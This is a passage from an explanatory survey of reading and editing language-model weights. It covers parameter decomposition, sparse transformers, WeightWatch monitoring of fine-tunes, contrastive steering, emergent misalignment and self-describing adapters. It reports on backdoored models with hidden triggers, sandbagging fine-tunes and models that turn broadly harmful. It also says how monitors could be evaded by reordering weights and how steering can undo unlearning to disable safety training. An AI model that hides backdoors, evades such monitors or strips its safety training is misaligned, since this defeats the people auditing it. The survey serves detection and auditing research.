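1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

With b = −0.31, the final output is 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the other four, as it should be. The connection of −0.81 between features 1 and 3 has no effect here, although it is the largest in magnitude apart from each feature's connection to itself.

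The −0.81 does matter when features 1 and 3 are both on. The model then outputs zero for both of them and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. If features 1 and 3 rarely occur together in the training data, this mistake adds very little to the training loss. But the matrix doesn't show how often they occur together, so an examiner can't tell from it whether the −0.81 is important. Researchers call such side effects of overlapping directions interference.

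Gao, Rajaram and colleagues point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that interference also causes trouble in work on commercial models. Some of that work replaces MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using many features, few of which are active at once. The overall weights between these features were so noisy that the researchers had to calculate the connections separately for each prompt to get a clear circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task.

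### Bilinear layers

Nonlinear functions are the other big obstacle to reading MLPs, and one way around it is to build models without them. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them together. Pearce and colleagues showed in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that you can decompose such a layer exactly. Any single output of the layer is a quadratic function of the input x, described by a symmetric matrix B, and the eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of B give

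xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

For a neuron that multiplies its two inputs, x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The output rises when the inputs are similar and falls when they are different. These two eigenvalues and their eigenvectors describe the neuron completely.

In small image classifiers, a few eigenvectors accounted for most of what the layer did, and many of them looked like recognisable parts of the images. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to spot overfitting and to design adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) from the weights alone. They also found circuits in small language models, but this needed data because the features came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn features from a model's activations.

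An exact decomposition doesn't solve the problem of interference, because a large eigenvalue could belong to a direction that real inputs never take. The formula also isn't exact for many current open models, because their MLPs multiply two sums together but apply a nonlinear function to one of them first.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks and uses data to decide which parts of the weights matter. It assumes that a model doesn't need all of its weights for every input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons in several layers, but there should still be some part of the weights that the model needs when the fact is relevant and that you could delete otherwise.

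Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) writes all the model's weights as a sum of components. It trains these components to add up to the original weights, to be simple (using few layers and few SVD terms), and to let the model produce each output with as few components as possible. For each input, APD runs the original model and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds up only the k components with the highest estimates, runs the resulting network, and adjusts the components to bring its output closer to the original model's.

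Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they already knew the correct decomposition. The method found one component for each of the five features in the pentagon model, and it separated 100 functions that another network computed with 50 neurons.

APD takes a lot of compute and memory, because each component is as large as the whole model. Its results also depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. In the network with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, concluded that this split was wrong, probably because of a poor choice of k, and that the matrix was a single component that the network used for every input. Braun and Bushnaq co-wrote both papers, so they were correcting their own earlier interpretation. If they could misread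 a network with 50 neurons, a decomposition of a much larger one can't be trusted just because it looks plausible.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) makes each piece much smaller. It splits every matrix into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads one direction and writes another. This is like the SVD, but SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to separate features in superposition.

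SPD also replaces k with a causal importance g for every subcomponent, which small auxiliary networks predict for each input. If g is 1, the model needs the subcomponent, and if g is 0, removing it should make no difference. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from zero to full. SPD trains the subcomponents so that the model's output stays the same whatever the random numbers are, and penalises high values of g so that it marks as few subcomponents as possible as important.

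Removing unimportant subcomponents in random combinations is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both would leave the output unchanged, but deleting either one alone would cause a large error, so SPD has to treat both as important.

On the toy networks, SPD recovered the known components more accurately than APD, which had made them about 10% too small. Bushnaq and colleagues also added a 2×2 identity matrix to the pentagon model and allowed SPD up to 20 subcomponents for it. SPD used only two, the minimum that can add up to the matrix. This is encouraging because methods that decompose activations tend to find more and narrower features as the number allowed increases, a problem known as feature splitting.

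### Decomposing a small language model

The interpretability company Goodfire published the first decomposition of a full language model in 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

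L_random is the test from SPD. L_adversarial is a harder version, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of changes to unimportant subcomponents that most damages the output. L_importance keeps the number of important subcomponents low. L_frequency penalises subcomponents that are important too often, which makes VPD less likely to combine unrelated mechanisms in one subcomponent. L_remainder shrinks the part of the original matrix that the subcomponents leave out.

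VPD divides a model's weights into pieces, but it needs more than the weights to do this, because it finds where to divide them by running the model on a large amount of text. It can therefore miss hidden behaviours. If the text never includes a backdoor's trigger, the weights behind the backdoor will seem unimportant on every input, and nothing will lead VPD to isolate them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, and on average only 205 were important for a given token. When they varied the maximum from half to four times the original in separate runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders,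 the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the maximum.

The important subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour only approximately. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text, compared with 2.94 to 3.02 when only the important subcomponents are used, depending on the cut-off for importance. The model had already reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

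The decomposition also fails under a long search for damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal because the search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts of the network. That seems reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough, which makes it hard to say when a decomposition can be trusted.

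### The circuits VPD found

VPD's most useful results may be on attention, because a behaviour can involve several heads, and studying each head's QK product separately can hide this. In the model's second attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that were important for nearly every token and had large weights in several heads. They calculated from the weights how strongly the two interact at different distances, using data only to choose the sign. The interaction was strongest between nearby tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

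They also traced predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The strongest route carries information associated with women from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Deleting one subcomponent on this route from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". This is causal evidence, the strongest grade of result for reading weights.

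This explanation is far from complete, though. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her" with everything else removed, and found a set of six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But those six were not enough to suppress the model's other possible answers. When an adversary chose which of the removed subcomponents to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

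Requiring the set to survive an adversary increased it from six subcomponents to 150, only a few of which the researchers explained. Even then, the probability of "her" fell to 0.443 in the worst case they found. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, since most methods for finding circuits involve no adversary. If they are right, diagrams of how a model does something deserve much less trust until someone has tested them against an adversary.

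### Editing a model through its components

If subcomponents are real parts of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that was active on the eyes of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", without further training.

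They compared this edit with adapters trained to do the same thing. An adapter trained on ten examples caused fewer unwanted changes than the manual edit in the text around emoticons, but more in text generally. An adapter trained on 947 examples caused fewer in both. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges that there is still a gap. The researchers say they picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

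A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by fine-tuning the same 67-million-weight model through its subcomponents. Training only the subcomponent whose description mentioned only German improved the results. The test was small and exploratory, but it suggests that the descriptions can help people choose which weights to train.

In the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" to use at scale on models people care about. They have not yet published a demonstration of this. The largest Qwen3.5 model has nearly 6,000 times as many weights as the one they decomposed. Earlier work came closest to a widely used model by applying SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

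### Training models with mostly zero weights

Training a model that people can read may be easier than decomposing one they can't. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has very few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

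To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value, and counted its connections. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

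In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out the circuit without any examples of the task.

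They also used a circuit to predict failures. When the model closes a list, it has to decide whether that list is inside another one. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake long nested lists for unnested ones. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so it should make the model mistake an unnested list for a nested one. The full model made both mistakes. This is one of the clearest examples of how reading a computation can help with reliability, because the researchers used the circuit to choose which inputs to test.

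The main drawback is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable ordinary models. Making a model wider without adding more nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, some neurons had more than one role, and each circuit they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time. Gao and colleagues don't expect models like these ever to match the most capable ones.

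They have therefore tried using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

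For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception. This would take far fewer resources than explaining everything the model does, but they haven't tested it. It would also have the same weakness as VPD, since someone would need to know what the behaviour looks like to collect the text.

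## Using weight differences to monitor and correct a fine-tuned model

An examiner who has both a fine-tuned model and its base model doesn't need to understand the whole network to study what fine-tuning changed. For any matrix and any activations a,

W_fine-tuned a − W_base a = ΔW a

Subtracting one matrix from the other cancels out everything they have in common. The base model may have learned from trillions of tokens and the fine-tune from a few thousand examples, so ΔW contains much less to explain.

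The change is also often concentrated in a few directions. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simple argument for why. When gradient descent fits a single example, each update to a matrix is a column multiplied by a row. The column depends on the error, but the row is always the input, so ΔW has only one SVD piece however many steps the training takes, as in the four-weight example. The argument is only approximate in a deep network, because the input to a matrix shifts as earlier layers change, but a fine-tune that repeats one theme should still keep changing the weights in similar directions.

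*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found this pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning barely changed the singular vectors of the attention matrices studied. Most of the top singular vectors of ΔW, however, matched the subject of the fine-tuning data. For example, after training on photographs of flowers, they corresponded to phrases such as "alpine flowers".

### How WeightWatch flags unusual inputs

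Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, monitors a fine-tuned model without access to its training data. In each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in attention and one in the MLP. It then takes the SVD of each difference and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each.

Next, WeightWatch runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction. Suppose the range for one direction is −0.10 to 0.15. If a token in a new prompt scores 0.40, WeightWatch flags the prompt and widens the range to include the new value.

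The false-positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. A new ordinary input has a 1/n chance of being the highest of n inputs along a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%.

WeightWatch takes its directions from ΔW, so it doesn't need examples of the behaviour it is supposed to catch, though it isn't a weights-only method because it also runs the model. Zhong and Raghunathan compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. On one backdoored model, PCA separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when it included ten. A single direction from ΔW separated them without any triggered examples.

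### Tests on backdoored models

The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B trained to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger. WeightWatch flagged 97% to 100% of triggered prompts for four of the five published LoRA backdoors. It flagged 93% to 100% for models with all their weights fine-tuned, and 99.7% for five models poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The false-positive rate was below 1% in every case.

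WeightWatch did poorly on the fifth LoRA backdoor. It flagged only 27% of the triggered prompts, or 67% when it also monitored the replies, although Zhong and Raghunathan claim 93% to 100% across all the set-ups in their introduction. Any of three triggers would activate this backdoor, and they think detection was poor because two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. When they retrained the backdoor with three unusual triggers, the rates rose to 53% and 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

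The results also depend on how cleanly the backdoor was trained. In an earlier version, WeightWatch flagged an average of 38% to 82% of triggered prompts for the fully fine-tuned models, depending on the trigger type. Zhong and Raghunathan then replaced the small, inconsistent training set, which had made the models incoherent, and got the much higher rates above. A real attacker might well train a messy backdoor too.

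On the five poisoned models, WeightWatch did far better than methods that only run the model. BEAT, which detects triggers from a model's replies, caught between 0.3% and 32% of them at a false-positive rate of 2%, though it was tested on more varied conversations than its developers had used. Another baseline ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and measured the size of the difference in their activations. It caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, but also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. The fine-tuning had combined ordinary safety training with poisoning, and the weights provided individual directions that can separate the two, while the total size of the change in activations can't.

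An attacker who knows about WeightWatch could evade it by reordering the model's hidden dimensions so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this but point out that the difference from the base model would then be suspiciously large. Another limitation is that WeightWatch flags a triggered prompt only after someone has sent it. Recovering the trigger words in advance is a separate problem.

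### Undoing what a model was trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on three published unlearned models. They counted a prompt as unusual if it asked about a forgotten topic. When replies were included, the method flagged 91% of these prompts for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for Circuit Breaker, a model trained not to produce harmful content. It flagged only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positives stayed below 2%.

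They also used the directions to try to reverse the unlearning. When a prompt moves the activations a outside the normal range along a direction u, they remove that component:

a_new = a − (a·u)u

For example, removing the component of a = (3, 4) along u = (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Zephyr scored 63.7% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. Removing the components raised the score to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss. To recover that much, Zhong and Raghunathan had to narrow the normal ranges until the method interfered with 8.5% of ordinary inputs. At the usual setting, the score rose only to 39.7%.

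With Circuit Breaker, the researchers began the model's reply with a sentence agreeing to help. These attacks never succeeded without steering, but succeeded 82% of the time with it. The Harry Potter model recovered much less, and still attributed the books to R. L. Stine after steering. The other two models evidently retained much of the ability that had supposedly been removed. An auditor could use the same procedure to check a developer's claim about unlearning, but an attacker could use it to disable safety training.

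### What the differences revealed about released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find out what fine-tuning had changed in three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and collected those with the highest and lowest values for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what ten conversations from each end had in common.

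The summaries for Qwen mentioned emoji 26 times, compared with once for OLMo and twice for Llama. To check this, the researchers wrote 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summaries correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most, but they didn't reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama. The check didn't include the base models, so it can't show that Qwen's emoji use came from fine-tuning.

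OLMo's training data is public, so the summaries could be compared with it more directly. Political content made up 3.7% of one sample of its fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. Three summaries mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only 0.13% of the sample. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can train on data without its behaviour changing much. That is plausible, but it means an auditor can't conclude from a missing topic that the model never trained on it.

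Some directions also mix several functions. For one direction in Llama, the most extreme conversation was about Chinese politics, but most of the others were about programming or Japanese, and the ten-word summary only mentioned sentences being cut off. Like VPD, this kind of audit misses any behaviour that the text it uses doesn't trigger.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Developers can also use weight differences to change a model. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this idea in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). If θ stands for all the weights of a model, the task vector τ is θ_fine-tuned − θ_base, and

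θ_new = θ_base + λτ

A positive λ adds what the fine-tune learned, and a negative λ removes it. Ilharco and colleagues reported that subtracting task vectors could reduce toxic text, and that adding several could combine skills in one model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why skills can be combined, reporting that adding two task vectors roughly adds the features each would produce separately. In later tests reported in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), however, image and language models with several task vectors added had only 77% to 91% of the accuracy of separate fine-tunes.

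Task vectors are a crude way to correct a behaviour. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, also learns the length, format and subject matter of those answers. Subtracting the task vector removes all of this together. Fierro and Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in 2025 to avoid the problem. They fine-tune one copy of the model towards a trait (θ⁺) and another away from it (θ⁻), and use the difference:

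θ_new = θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. For example, a model might have two weights, one for sycophancy and one for answer length, both equal to 1. Training on sycophantic answers changes them to (1.3, 1.5), and training on frank answers of the same length changes them to (0.8, 1.5). The ordinary task vector, which is the sycophantic model minus the base model, is (0.3, 0.5). Subtracting it from the base model gives (0.7, 0.5), which changes length more than sycophancy. The contrastive difference, which is the sycophantic model minus the frank one, is (0.5, 0). Subtracting that from the base model gives (0.5, 1), so length stays the same. Real fine-tunes won't match this neatly, but any changes they share will cancel.

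### How well contrastive steering works

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested contrastive steering independently on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They prompted each model to be sycophantic, act evil or hallucinate (make things up), and then tried to suppress the trait. Another language model scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The last column below gives the model's score after contrastive steering on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

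| Model and trait | No edit | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive steering | Maths after contrastive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.6 (77.1) |
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.2 (77.1) |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 (77.1) |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 80.4 (78.5) |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 (78.5) |
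| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 74.6 (78.5) |

Contrastive steering suppressed every trait more than task vectors or activation steering did. It suppressed sycophancy without harming mathematical ability. But suppressing hallucination almost completely destroyed that ability in Llama, and suppressing evil severely damaged it in Qwen. A developer could easily have missed this damage, because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only four points for Llama and one point for Qwen.

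Perin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their procedure may have put this one at a disadvantage. They chose the strength of each edit, k, by how much it amplified the trait, then reversed the sign to suppress it. A smaller k might have preserved the model's mathematical ability.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In these tests it had a weaker effect on the trait but did less damage to maths ability, and no maths score fell below 74. One disadvantage is that it acts on every token, whether or not the trait is present. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) found that subtracting a sycophancy direction at every token consistently removed some of the model's knowledge.

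Perin and colleagues propose converting a steering vector s into a weight change sqᵀ, where q comes from the SVD of the original matrix and the model's average activations. For an input x, this adds s(q·x) to the output, so the amount of steering depends on the input. At the same layer and over the same range of strengths, the weight edit gave a better trade-off than activation steering between controlling the trait and preserving knowledge. It also needs no fine-tuning, which accounts for most of the computation in contrastive steering.

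These large reductions may not carry over to everyday use, because they were measured on prompts that contained explicit requests for the trait. On three existing tests of whether a model agrees with a user's opinions, Perin and colleagues' sycophancy edit reduced Llama's scores only from 95 to 92, from 91 to 88 and from 83 to 75.

### The same arithmetic after reinforcement learning

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used a similar contrast on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had learned to write programs by reinforcement learning. With a loose reward, a program only had to pass small tests, so slow brute-force solutions earned full marks. A strict reward also required it to pass large ones. The researchers subtracted the loose model from the strict one and moved further in the same direction:

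θ_new = θ_strict + m(θ_strict − θ_loose)

The edit controlled the behaviour that the reward had encouraged. With m = 1, the new model's programs were on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on the 141 problems that both solved. Its programs also ran out of time or memory less often, a larger improvement than either training run had achieved alone. However, more of them gave wrong answers, so the share of hard problems solved hardly changed for moderate values of m. Larger values made the model produce badly formatted output.

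### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow bad task can make it broadly harmful, which they called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. If a few directions cause the broad change, removing them might reverse it.

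Small adapters provide some evidence that the change is concentrated, with a few attention heads accounting for much of the misalignment but not all of it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three adapters for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked the attention heads by how much they contributed to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. Replacing the output of each adapter's top five heads with the base model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had less effect.

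Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four subjects, the differences in activations gave four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.51 on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

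Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions cause misalignment, but removing them had a serious drawback, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

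The tendency survived all three edits that Nadaf made to the weights after training. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activation pattern behind the misalignment formed again inside the directions the edit had cleared. Removing those directions from the weight updates during training didn't work either. The rate was 26.6% with the removal and 26.7% without it. This is probably because the directions were already in the model, so fine-tuning only had to make the model use them, and many different weight changes could do that.

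*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports more encouraging results from editing weights. Setting a small set of weights to zero substantially reduced emergent misalignment in every case tested, and zeroing weights identified in one subject often reduced it in another. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a large reduction can still leave some misalignment, and Nadaf's failures come from one model. Neither paper gives developers a reliable way to repair a misaligned model by editing it.

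Any such edit also needs some advantage over simply retraining the model on good examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), harmful fine-tunes took 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor, and the researchers used the same settings to train models back towards good behaviour. Contrastive steering requires two fine-tunes, so it doesn't save compute over retraining, which requires one.

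### Unknown base models and large fine-tunes

Monitoring is unreliable without the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights of the five poisoned models and accepted a false-positive rate of about 10%. They caught every triggered prompt for two of the models and 41% for a third, but only 6% to 7% for the other two, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The strongest directions in a full weight matrix mostly reflect pretraining, so a backdoor may or may not appear among them.

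WeightWatch can detect a backdoor even when fine-tuning has also taught the model other things. It compared the five poisoned models with the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, so the weight differences reflected both the safety training and the backdoor. It still detected nearly every use of the backdoors. But a commercial developer's fine-tuning can cover mathematics, coding, refusals and dozens of languages, and WeightWatch keeps only 20 directions from a matrix that may have 4,096. It could therefore miss a backdoor that changes the weights less than the rest of the training does. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't test a backdoor hidden in such broad fine-tuning.

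Zheng and colleagues found that the weight difference between their two reinforcement-learning models was spread over many directions and almost evenly across most layers. Yet swapping only the middle half of the layers reproduced the full change in behaviour, so the size of a weight change was a poor guide to which layers produced the change in behaviour.

The weight arithmetic still worked because the two models started from the same point and differed only in the reward. The second training run had already isolated the behaviour, so the developer did not need to find a few meaningful directions. An outside auditor with one finished model would have to produce that second run, which requires knowing which behaviour to isolate.

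## Training language models to describe weights in words

Zhong and Raghunathan's summaries of what fine-tuning had changed couldn't include a behaviour that none of their conversations triggered. Several groups have tried to avoid this limitation by training a language model to describe a weight difference directly.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines the task as correctly answering, in plain language, a question about how a language model M differs from a fine-tuned version M′. An example is "What topic have you been trained on?" The question can be about anything, so a method that always answered correctly would amount to a full understanding of what the fine-tuning changed.

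Training such a method takes thousands of fine-tunes with known labels. Researchers can make these cheaply by choosing the label first. For example, they choose "Harry Potter", prompt an existing model to answer questions like a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tune a copy of M on the replies. Goel and colleagues trained more than 40,000 adapters this way. At $2 an hour for a processor, each adapter cost between 0.2 and 2.4 cents, not counting the cost of generating the text.

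The drawback is that a label records what the researchers meant to teach, and the model may also learn other things. If researchers had trained the emergently misaligned models from the previous section as examples for this method, they would have labelled them "writes insecure code", with no mention of praising dictators. A system trained on such labels would learn to leave out the side effects that an auditor most wants to know about.

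### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single low-rank adapter A that makes fine-tuned models describe themselves. At each step, the program adds A to one of the fine-tuned models, Mᵢ, asks it the question qᵢ, and adjusts A to make the correct answer yᵢ more probable. It leaves the weights of Mᵢ alone. Over n fine-tunes, the loss is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

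If the fine-tunes are varied enough, the same adapter should also work on new ones made from the same base model.

In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model a hidden topic. For example, one model brought up the NBA whenever a prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and three particular digits, and otherwise behaved like the base model. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. Another language model scored each guess at the topic from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical).

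| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions, each with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Trained adapter, no trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

In the rows with 20 questions, a separate model guessed the topic from the replies. With the trigger, its accuracy is about the best anyone could achieve by running the model, and the adapter matched that accuracy without the trigger. Goel and colleagues also gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 access to both the base and fine-tuned models. The agent did poorly without the trigger, and even 100 queries weren't enough on Qwen3 4B, so the adapter was extracting information that ordinary testing missed.

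The adapter also worked on some fine-tunes made differently from those it was trained on. Its training examples had a single SVD piece per matrix, but it did just as well on fine-tunes with up to 64. On models with all their weights fine-tuned, it scored 4.58 for Gemma but only 2.75 for Qwen. Its score hardly dropped when the code was replaced with an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training.

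However, each adapter learned to answer only one question about one type of fine-tune. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories written from one headline, without including the headline. An adapter trained to recover headlines scored 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. Asking the model for a news story and summarising the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so running the model already worked fairly well. Qwen's topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and its headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics.

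The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to state the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models they tried. They compare the problem to a computer program that prints "yes" only if its input has a certain hash (a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse). It is easy to see from the program that it might print "yes", but much harder to find an input that makes it do so. Similarly, an adapter may only need to set off some version of the hidden behaviour to name the topic, whereas naming the trigger would mean running the model's trigger detector backwards. They acknowledge that this explanation is partly speculation, but it fits their results, in which the adapters could describe the hidden behaviour but not identify the inputs that cause it.

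### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same idea with a larger model and far more varied behaviours. They made 682 fine-tunes, mostly of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, in eight categories that included backdoors, harmful roles, rarely shown quirks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They asked general questions, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" The correct answers were first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

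They also added a stage after the usual training to reduce invented reports. They applied the adapter to fine-tunes it had not been trained on, and another model scored the accuracy of each report from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to make the higher-scoring report more probable. Other pairs combined the correct description with a description of an unrelated behaviour, so that a plausible description of the wrong model counted as an error.

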